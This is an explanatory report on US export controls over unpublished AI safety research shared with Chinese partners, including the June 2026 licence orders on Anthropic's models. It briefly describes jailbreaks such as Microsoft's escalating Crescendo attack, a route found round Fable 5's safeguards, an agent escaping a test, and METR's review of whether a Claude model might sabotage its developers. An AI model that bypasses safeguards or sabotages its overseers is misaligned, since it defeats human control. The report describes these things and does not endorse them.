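The collaborators begin by exchanging ideas for the proposal. The Boston professor can draw on earlier unrestricted university research, but not on secret work for a company. Before signing, the universities' lawyers check for a standard clause that makes all exchanged information confidential. Such a clause might protect a company in a commercial deal, but here it could remove the exclusion.

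Both groups download an open-weight model and the San Francisco code, which are already public, and run them on their own computers. For the next year they talk every week and share a folder of scripts, logs and abandoned experiments. The exclusion covers all of it, including what the Boston group tells a Chinese doctoral student in the same building.

The groups write the paper together, post it and release the code. A Zhipu engineer then writes to ask why they dropped one of their training schedules. If the answer lay in unpublished company work, the San Francisco team could not safely email it. The Boston professor can probably answer, because the schedule arose during fundamental research and nobody has decided to keep it secret.

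### How one change affects the project

If Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, pays for the research instead of the charity, the exclusion can still apply, because § 734.8 does not depend on who the sponsor is and the EAR do not forbid Americans to take a listed firm's money. The professors may report their findings to Zhipu as they go. If Zhipu also wants help with an unreleased chatbot, and the results will stay private, that work is not fundamental research, and the Americans would need a licence for any new technology they pass on.

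Accepting foreign funding may also cause universities problems outside the export rules. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (2026) reports that the State Department is cracking down on universities that accept funds from organisations on US watch lists.

An American AI company offers to fund the research if it can veto publication of the paper. If the professors accept, their findings are subject to the EAR from the start. The professor can no longer answer the Zhipu engineer. The Tsinghua partner can still receive EAR99 findings without a licence, but sharing any findings about listed toxins would require one.

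**A partner university on the Entity List.** If Harbin Institute of Technology, which BIS listed in 2020, takes Tsinghua's place, the project's findings remain outside the EAR and the weekly calls can continue. But the listing restricts much more of what the Boston group can bring to the project. The group would need a licence to share an unpublished software tool it built for a company, or to lend an ordinary computer. It would also have to stop if it learned that its work supported weapons development or military intelligence, which § 744.6 restricts.

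An American lab lets the Boston group test a confidential, unreleased frontier model. The lab may check the paper for secrets it supplied, and the contract should describe the lab as a sponsor, because § 734.8 allows "a sponsor of research" to do this review. The lab may not reserve the right to cut findings that make its model look dangerous. The weights and any notes on training remain subject to the EAR. They are probably EAR99, so export law would let the Boston group show them to Tsinghua but not to Harbin, though the lab's own contract would no doubt forbid sharing them with either. The practical arrangement is for the Boston group to run the tests and send its partner the results.

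**Unreleased test items.** The groups write 500 questions and publish only 50. The 450 they withhold become subject to the EAR if they contain technology, but the method and the scores do not. Tsinghua can hold a full copy of the questions without a licence if they are ordinary, but a listed university may need one. Questions whose answers explain how to make a listed toxin would need a licence for either university, so the groups should settle what they will withhold before they write anything.

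### MIT and iFlytek

In 2018 the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed a five-year research agreement with iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. BIS listed iFlytek in October 2019. MIT ended the partnership in February 2020, after reviewing a planned project under stricter rules for funding from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. WIRED disclosed the decision that April.

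As with MIT's SenseTime project, the listing did not by itself require the university to stop. But if a university decides that a partner helps a police state, it has no reason to continue just because the EAR permit the work.

### What the counts of joint papers show

The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, the best-known recent study of such partnerships. For the study, the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks examined two state-backed laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which is separate from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), the two published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000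 of them with overseas co-authors.

The firm is concerned about the laboratories' connections. A senior scientist from the state electronics group CETC has directed SAIRI since 2020, and CETC built the policing system that Chinese authorities used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI's papers acknowledge the US National Science Foundation (NSF) 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. The Human Rights Foundation also points to a $13 million British programme at the University of Bath, which listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner and worked on recognising people by the way they walk.

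Some of the examples are weaker than they sound. The foundation presents AlphaTracker as a way to monitor people in crowds, while NTD describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour that can also recognise and follow individuals. The method might well work on people, but the foundation names no case in its announcement in which Chinese police used the results of a joint paper.

*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) examines a narrower group, laboratories that the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. It identifies nearly 1,800 articles that 45 of these laboratories published jointly with American institutions from January 2019 to July 2025. Of these articles, 313 acknowledged US federal funding. The associated American projects had received at least $943.5 million, nearly 72 per cent of it from the NSF. That money went to the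 American side, so the total does not measure support for Chinese laboratories.

About a third of the articles involved just three laboratories that study materials for military aircraft and spacecraft. This is stronger evidence of risk than the AI study offers, because the laboratories' purpose is clear without looking at their connections. But most of them omit the word "defence" from their English names, so an American professor might not know what that purpose is.

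Europe has similar ties. *AI entanglements*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, counted 36,951 joint European–Chinese papers on AI between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 16,386 had a Chinese co-author from an institution controlled by the military or closely tied to it. MERICS left Tsinghua out of this group although the university does important military AI research, so the second figure depends heavily on which institutions are counted.

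None of these figures measures unlawful exports. The papers are public, and § 734.8 exists to let researchers talk freely while they write them. Stoff and colleagues concede that co-authorship provides "little insight into the nature of the research engagements". A joint paper may come from years in a shared laboratory or from one email with a dataset attached. The studies also highlight tracking, materials and radar, so they show little about how often American and Chinese researchers test language models together.

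### Federal rules beyond the EAR

Since 2026, American professors have had to check who funds a project as well as whether the EAR apply. Under section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps a list of foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. From the 2026 fiscal year, it may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with any of them. Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026) quotes the version of the ban that applies to universities, which also covers using a listed institution's equipment and working with its employees.

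The Pentagon applies the same ban to its list of Chinese military companies, which has included Alibaba and Baidu since June. A Boston professor may therefore discuss unpublished findings with Alibaba's engineers under the EAR, but not as part of a joint project funded by the Pentagon.

In late July the Pentagon expanded the section 1286 list to 130 institutions, adding Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* counts 88 of the listed institutions in mainland China. The state-owned China Daily says that the restrictions cover co-authorship, but under the Department of War's guidance, a professor's record of co-authorship alone is not sufficient cause to reject a proposal.

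The Pentagon then ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, to review their foreign ties within two weeks (Physics World, 2026). By 19 October, the reviews had led universities to end more than 80 collaborations, according to a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

The NSF, which funds much of the basic computer science research in American universities, is following. In 2024 it introduced a system for weighing the risks of each project, and its head of research security said the country could not lead in science if it was "fixated on achieving zero risk". On 8 July 2026 it announced a ban instead, which it plans to introduce in the fiscal year that began in October. According to Ohio State University's summary, leading researchers on an NSF grant may not work with organisations on 12 US lists as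 part of the funded project. For as long as the grant lasts, they also may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its research money, even for a different project.

Mervis (2026) noted in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* that the lists named hundreds of Chinese institutions but not Tsinghua. So the Boston professor could use an NSF grant to work with Tsinghua but not with Harbin. A charity could still pay for the Harbin project, because the announced ban applies to collaborations funded by NSF. The university would have to certify compliance, and the law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* of liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes false statements made to obtain federal funds.

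Two proposals would go further:

- The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a bill in Congress, would forbid the use of any federal research award for collaboration with an organisation on a US restricted list.
- A White House budget office rule, proposed in May, would restrict foreign collaboration across federal grants. Its model is the Wolf Amendment, which bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that the Senate voted in August to block the rule until 11 December.

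Stoff and colleagues favour a different bill, the SAFE Research Act. It would deny science funding to people and institutions that collaborate with certain organisations controlled by foreign adversaries. The Boston professor could then lose an unrelated federal grant because of the charity's project with Harbin.

### The dispute over open research

Critics think § 734.8 rests on an outdated assumption from the 1985 policy behind it, that basic science is harmless enough to share. Stoff and colleagues argue that a Chinese defence laboratory reads basic science with weapons in mind, whatever the American partner intends, and ask what Washington would restrict if not this. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, adds that taxpayers should not subsidise China's military. Because his argument is about public money, it supports the funding rules better than it would support a change to the EAR.

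Scientists reply that they publish everything, and that Americans learn from these partnerships too. Steven Kivelson, a physicist at Stanford, told China Daily that Chinese groups lead the world in much of the experimental work on the materials he studies. He called security a "nonissue" for most university research, because Stanford forbids classified work and most proprietary work on campus. His point addresses the fear of stolen secrets but not Stoff's complaint about open work with military laboratories.

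The two sides also disagree about what a Chinese laboratory gains from a partnership that it could not get from the finished paper. If it gains little, a ban on collaboration does some harm to American science and protects almost nothing. MERICS notes that meaningful transfers of knowledge may occur during the research itself, which anyone who has repeated an experiment from a paper alone will find plausible. This supports the critics on radar or missile materials, but it favors collaboration on AI safety, because the advice that never reaches the paper is what an American would most want a Chinese developer to have. The NSF's ban depends on the partner's name, so it treats a joint study of hidden abilities in language models the same as a joint study of missile materials.

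## Sharing unpublished work with Chinese nationals inside US labs

The Boston professor can discuss unfinished work with a Chinese doctoral student because the results come from fundamental research. Company labs also employ many Chinese citizens, but they keep more of their work secret. The San Francisco team wants to show its unpublished test code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Under the EAR, that would count as exporting the code to China, even though it never left the building.

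### What counts as a release

Showing the colleague the code would be a deemed export under § 734.13, because it would release source code to a foreign person. In § 734.15, BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of either.

An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. A visitor who walks past a rack of servers does not learn how the company trained its models, so the tour is not a release, but letting a colleague watch someone scroll through the test code is. On this wording, a file that sits unopened in a shared folder has not yet been released to the people who could open it, though a lab might struggle to prove later that nobody did. Under § 734.19, sharing a password requires much the same permission as sharing the technology itself if the sender knows that doing so will release the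 technology without a required licence.

The deemed-export rule covers source code because a programmer can read it and learn how the program works. BIS excludes object code, the compiled version, which mostly just lets a person run the program. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco could run a compiled hacking tool that is on the control list, as long as nobody shows them the source or explains the design. Taking the same tool to Shanghai on a laptop would be an ordinary export. The exclusion seldom helps evaluation teams, because they write most of their code in Python and run it from the source.

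Section 734.17 defines "export" separately for encryption software. Inside the United States, that definition covers only transfers to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. A team that has written a cryptographic program to verify how a company trained a model can therefore show the source code to a Chinese colleague in the lab, but explaining unpublished encryption technology may still be a deemed export.

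### Who is a foreign person, and of which country

The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens, green card holders, and people protected under immigration law by 8 U.S.C. § 1324b(a)(3). The last group is mainly refugees and people granted asylum in the United States. Giving any of them technology inside the country is not an export, whatever passport they hold.

For everyone else, BIS assigns the release to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Place of birth does not matter.

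| Colleague in San Francisco | Foreign person? | Country of the deemed export |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | China |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No | None |
| Chinese citizen with asylum in the United States | No | None |
| Chinese citizen still waiting for an asylum decision | Yes | China |
| Born in Shanghai, became a Canadian citizen in 2019, on a work visa | Yes | Canada |
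| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain, on a US work visa | Yes | Britain |

The State Department's arms rules are stricter because they count every citizenship a foreign person has held. The Shanghai-born Canadian could therefore see an item BIS controls if it needs no licence for Canada, but not military data that the arms rules bar from China.

The immigration statute that protects refugees and green-card holders generally forbids employers to discriminate against them in hiring because of their citizenship status. A lab that kept all its Chinese-born staff away from a project as a precaution might comply with the EAR but break this law.

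### When a Chinese colleague needs a licence

A deemed export to China needs a licence only if sending the same material there would require one, and some exceptions are more generous for colleagues. The San Francisco team's report and test code are EAR99, so the team can show them to its Chinese colleague without a licence, subject to the usual checks on use. The same goes for its failed experiments and the company's training methods. This is why the rule never affects most safety researchers on work visas.

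The answer changes for a few kinds of material or recipient:

- **Biology.** The test answers that explain how to make a listed toxin need a licence, as do similar transcripts. The colleague can still work on the rest of the test.
- **Hacking tools.** The source code of the program that launches the model's attacks is on the control list. Licence Exception ACE may cover the release, because its limits on private recipients in China are looser for deemed exports.
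- **Visitors from listed firms.** If a Zhipu engineer spends three months at the lab while still working for Zhipu, showing them an unpublished method may amount to giving it to Zhipu. A former Zhipu engineer whom the lab has hired is in a different position.
- **A letter from BIS.** BIS can tell one company that a release needs a licence even if the material is EAR99.

A company can share results without a licence if it has cleared them for publication and they qualify as fundamental research. Otherwise, it can apply for a licence for the individual employee or give the controlled part of the work to someone else.

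The licence exception for university releases to full-time employees, § 740.13(f), does not cover Chinese nationals, because it excludes nationals of countries under a US arms embargo. A French postdoctoral researcher might qualify to see a company's controlled software, but a Chinese colleague would not. The employee must also live permanently in the United States for as long as the job lasts, and the university must warn them in writing not to pass the material to other foreigners without authorisation. Few doctoral students would qualify, as they are rarely full-time employees.

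American labs also employ Chinese researchers in cities such as London. If someone there shows a Chinese colleague technology subject to the EAR, BIS treats it as a "deemed reexport". Section 734.20 allows this if the technology could go to China without a licence. For more sensitive material, the office can sometimes rely on screening its staff for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries, which include regular travel there and continuing contact with their nationals. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of diversion. A Chinese safety researcher who keeps in touch with colleagues at Tsinghua is more likely to fail that screening, though those contacts also help the researcher explain each side's work to the other.

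Even if a deemed export needs no licence, a later transfer of the same information might. If the San Francisco colleague moves to Beijing and joins Zhipu, the unpublished method they remember is still of US origin, and explaining it to Zhipu would need a licence.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

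On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

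The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on that basis would, if applied across the industry, halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute.

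According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified, according to Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit greatly from that finding, but if it is right, the reported technique gave Chinese users little that they could not get at home.

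On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter ending the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. For the next four days, a Chinese engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, the more heavily guarded version of the same model.

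Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. In an X post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that BIS had evaluated the risks of diversion "now presented" by the two models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick's decision came 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

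### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. It claimed that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind most of the EAR (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

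Legion dropped the suit once it could use the models again. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane said the case had raised wider questions about government authority and the need for clear guidelines (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The court never decided those questions, so there is no ruling to guide the next company that receives such a letter.

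### The legal grounds and the objections to them

Lutnick relied on two sources of authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

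The fear had some basis. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials worried about such agencies using the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the determination had some factual basis, but objects to using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner, which meant that a Canadian at Legion needed the same permission as a Chinese intelligence officer.

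Commerce had often sent is-informed letters before, usually to stop American companies from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written before the letter's contents were known, called the letter's breadth unprecedented. It also noted speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Officials may simply have reacted hastily to Amazon's report, which would also fit the sequence of events.

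Four members of Congress, from both parties, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires when it identifies an emerging technology, and whether openly released models with the same ability remained unrestricted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is easier to defend for § 744.22(b), which is meant for quick notices to single exporters, than for the emerging-technology power.

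#### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Commerce's biggest legal problem was that Anthropic's customers never received the models. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on. The 2009 opinion dealt with firms that rent out computing power, and the 2011 one with foreign administrators who maintain a provider's servers. Together they are the basis for BIS's long-held view that hosting software for remote use is not in itself an export. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

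Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown reasons that legislators would not need to grant a power BIS already had. That is a fair inference, though members sometimes propose bills to remove doubt. BIS has since restricted remote access to advanced chips, but it did so through a published rule, which Morrison Foerster says has been in force since 19 November 2026. The rule concerns computing power rather than answers from a model.

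Commerce might have replied that a powerful model differs from ordinary online software because its answers can contain controlled technology, such as instructions for building certain attack programs. Mayer Brown suggests a similar, narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was worried about what people could make the models produce. That argument supports controlling the dangerous answers, but it doesn't easily support requiring a licence for a Canadian developer who wants help with legal software.

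A second possible reply is that an account login is similar to a software key, which under § 734.19(b) of the EAR generally has the same classification as the program it lets someone use. But § 734.19(b) seems to have been written for software or hardware that the user already has, and applying it to every online account would cover much of the internet industry.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws on technology transfers to the mere use of a model. That objection is weaker for Anthropic's staff, because an engineer on the safeguards team may read the model's source code and discuss its training, which is a release on any reading of § 734.15. Anthropic would normally need no licence to share this material with a Chinese engineer, because it is most likely EAR99, but an is-informed letter can impose a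 licence requirement. Commerce could therefore make a better case for restricting some employees than for restricting customers. It would still have to explain how an engineer in San Francisco posed a risk of military-intelligence use, which would be hard to do for "every foreign employee".

### Is a model sold to everyone by subscription "published"?

Another objection relies on § 734.7, which counts information as published when anyone who wants a subscription can buy one. Fable 5 was on sale to the public. If selling subscriptions had published the model, it would have been outside the EAR, and Lutnick could not have used § 744.22, which applies only to items subject to the EAR.

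Fable 5 itself is unpublished, however many people use it. Subscribers receive answers to their own questions, but Anthropic keeps the weights, source code and training methods, so subscribers cannot share these the way a magazine's readers can share what is in its articles.

The answers are a separate matter, since each counts as published or not according to what it contains.

The subscription argument is still a problem for Commerce, because the letter rests on the assumption that giving someone access to a model means exporting it. On that assumption, selling access to the whole public looks much like making the model available to the public, which would put it outside the EAR. But if access doesn't transfer the model, there was no export of the model to license.

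Commerce could respond that access releases the model to each customer, but not "without restriction to any individual", because Anthropic doesn't sell to everyone. The company does not offer its models in China, and it can close an account that breaks its rules. On that view, Fable 5 was more like a proprietary course than a magazine. But a company that sold to anyone, anywhere, would then have a stronger claim to the exclusion than one that kept Chinese users out, which Commerce presumably doesn't want.

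Mythos 5 raises no such puzzle, because only selected organisations could use it. The argument also would not obviously cover outputs that someone obtains by defeating Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had tried to withhold those outputs, so it is hard to say that it had made them available to the public.

Selling a model does not make the company's internal notes on it public.

### What the case means for Chinese safety staff

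Under the ordinary rules, a Chinese citizen on a work visa can do almost any job on a safety team. The June letter immediately changed that for two models, although no one at Anthropic had mishandled a file. A ban on access affects people who test safeguards sooner than people who write policy, because testers have to use the model, often in a less guarded form. Until 26 June, foreign members of Anthropic's safety teams needed a licence to test their repairs on those models. It is unclear how much this slowed the work.

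The letter put British and Canadian engineers under the same restriction as Chinese ones, and Lutnick's exemption on 26 June covered all of Anthropic's foreign employees. If Anthropic had applied for individual licences instead, applications for Chinese citizens would probably have met more suspicion, because China is one of the countries named in the rule on military intelligence.

Green-card holders were in a different position, although public descriptions of the order made this unclear. Anthropic wrote of "any foreign national", which in ordinary English includes a Chinese citizen with a green card. In the sentence quoted from the letter, Lutnick used "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders under the EAR. A lab that receives a similar order should follow the legal definition, or it may deny access to permanent residents unnecessarily and invite a discrimination complaint.

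Commerce withdrew the letter but kept the power to send another. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems could trigger licence obligations at other companies too. It suggests BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models were covered. That would be fairer to companies, though it might turn a short emergency into a lasting restriction on foreign staff.

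The government can also limit a release without a letter. In late June another developer, OpenAI, gave its next model first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's account of the new approach to AI. Such a request creates no licence requirement that an employee or customer could challenge.

HSF Kramer reports that between the shutdown and the end of the controls, Anthropic updated its online privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply. The policy covers users and does not address which staff may work with a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of people who use AI.

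With such data, a company could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. That would spare American customers a shutdown but also make the order easier for the government to impose. In June the government faced complaints from American businesses that had lost the models along with everyone else. If only people on visas and customers abroad lost access, fewer voters would notice, and a Chinese safety researcher could be locked out for much longer than 18 days.

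## What safety material reaches Chinese firms and what stays behind

Chinese developers cannot always get unpublished work from American labs, but they use a good deal of what those labs and other Western researchers have published. The best evidence is in the Chinese developers' own technical reports, which name the tests and training methods they used.

### Borrowed methods and tests

In its December 2024 report on the V3 model, DeepSeek wrote that it had used "constitutional AI" for part of the training. Anthropic had published this safety method two years earlier as a way to make a model harmless without people grading every answer. The developer writes principles, the model judges answers against them, and training favours the answers that do best. DeepSeek used the method to improve V3's answers to general questions that have no checkable answer, with V3's own votes as the feedback,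 and reported better results on subjective tests.

When DeepSeek described its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, it gave results on six public safety benchmarks. One was a collection of hostile prompts that Anthropic released. Another, HarmBench, came from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and its academic partners. DeepSeek found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, worked better on open models than on closed ones.

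Moonshot, a Beijing developer, tested its Kimi K2 model in 2025 with Promptfoo, an American open-source program that generates hostile prompts. The tests included Crescendo, an attack published by Microsoft researchers in 2024 that starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards a forbidden one. Alibaba released its guard models, Qwen3Guard, in 2025 and compared them with Meta's Llama Guard on public test sets that included HarmBench.

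Chinese labs also use each other's work. In its 2024 report on the GLM-4 models, Zhipu used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test from Tsinghua. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework's "yellow lines" give early warning, and its "red lines" mark risks that a developer should not accept. These lines resemble the capability thresholds that American labs had published earlier. The resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing than the use of a named tool, because companies from both countries had already promised in Seoul to set such limits.

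A citation shows that somebody at the company ran a test, but not whether a bad result would have delayed a release. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The models' developers had access to plenty of published work on such safeguards.

The available counts cover the papers Chinese researchers write, not the foreign research they use. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over the previous six months, and 11 research groups wrote a substantial share of them. Some papers were about power-seeking models or ways to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which Western researchers also study. Concordia has since issued a 2026 edition, and in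 July it launched a new version of a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models, according to AI Safety in China.

Some public documents have contributors from both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its contributors.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

In October 2026 Moonshot took a precaution that resembles published Western research. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and from the tasks it practiced by trial and error. Moonshot wanted to weaken the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws without harming its general programming skill.

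In Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without filtering, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relaying Reuters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33 per cent. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.5 points over Kimi K3, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

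Moonshot said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws, so an open model could improve greatly and still meet that standard. That improvement would give more hacking skill to people who cannot get the restricted American models.

Western researchers had published work on filtering at least a year earlier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then tried to teach the finished models the removed material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it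 had filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for its open gpt-oss models.

It is unclear whether Moonshot learned from this research. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes Moonshot's announcement of the filtering as a launch post rather than a technical report, though an unusually frank one about the hacking tests. Companies seldom say in a launch post where an idea came from, and the news coverage doesn't link the filtering to earlier papers. Moonshot may have followed Western work or reached the method alone, since leaving out what a model shouldn't learn is an obvious thing to try.

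Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge. A programmer who understands how software works already knows much of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot wanted to keep that knowledge in the model. This may be why the score fell so little.

Since 4 November, anyone has been able to download the weights, check the 81 per cent figure, and retrain the public model on hacking material to see how quickly the skill comes back. Outsiders cannot check the 90.5 per cent figure because Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version.

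### Why some material stays inside the lab

Labs hold back other safety material for three main reasons: export law, commercial secrecy and the danger of making it public. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each matters when an American lab deals with a Chinese company.

| Material | Export law | Commercial secrecy | Danger of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of an incident | Matters mainly for listed firms | High | High until developers fix the flaw |
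| Results on unreleased models | Rarely matters | High | Usually low |
| Hazardous test items | High for listed toxins and attack programs | Moderate | High |
| Internal safeguards | Matters mainly for listed firms | High | High |

Companies have reasons to withhold details of safety incidents. Describing how an agent escaped a test may invite lawsuits and bad headlines, and attackers can use the description until developers fix the flaw. Some accounts appear later. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident. Chinese developers can read it, though a private account during the attack would have been more useful to them.

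A lab's results on unreleased models reveal what it will sell next and how far ahead it is. The lab could probably share the scores alone, even with Zhipu, but it has little reason to, and Zhipu would not learn much from a score without the method behind it.

Hazardous test questions are the clearest example of safety material that is too dangerous to publish. A lab that has written 200 good questions about making a toxin would not post them even if it were legal, and publishing them would also spoil the test.

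Internal safeguards include the exact settings of the filters that screen a chatbot's messages, and the tricks that still get past them. A list of those tricks would help another developer fix the same weaknesses, but it would help an attacker just as much. Labs publish part of this work. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, but its customers cannot see every rule the company applies to its own service.

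If BIS repealed the EAR, the labs would still keep their unreleased results and toxin questions, and most of their incident reports would stay with their lawyers. Repeal would matter in a narrower case, when a lab wants to share a finding with a listed firm without publishing it. Nobody knows how often that happens, because a lab that decides not to send a warning has no reason to announce it. The law may also discourage exchanges that it does not forbid, as it did when IEEE excluded Huawei's reviewers.

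### The evidence that Anthropic showed to METR

A case from November 2026 shows that safety material can stay private for reasons that have little to do with the EAR. Anthropic gave METR internal data so that METR could assess how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, saying that it could accelerate other developers.

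The EAR did not require the redaction. Anthropic was free to publish the evidence, which was probably EAR99 even while unpublished. The redaction keeps the evidence from OpenAI and Google as much as from Zhipu.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions could be commercial, since a company that has learned how to speed up its research gains by keeping the method to itself. The reason could also be protective. If faster progress is dangerous, helping every competitor go faster is harmful, and a company could sincerely worry about that. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart because both lead to the same redactions. At least the company did not hide the evidence from everyone, since METR could examine it.

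Anthropic had used this arrangement before. It gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, and METR described the redactions in its published review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it saw five passages that the company had removed from the public text and a private supplement with some results of internal monitoring.

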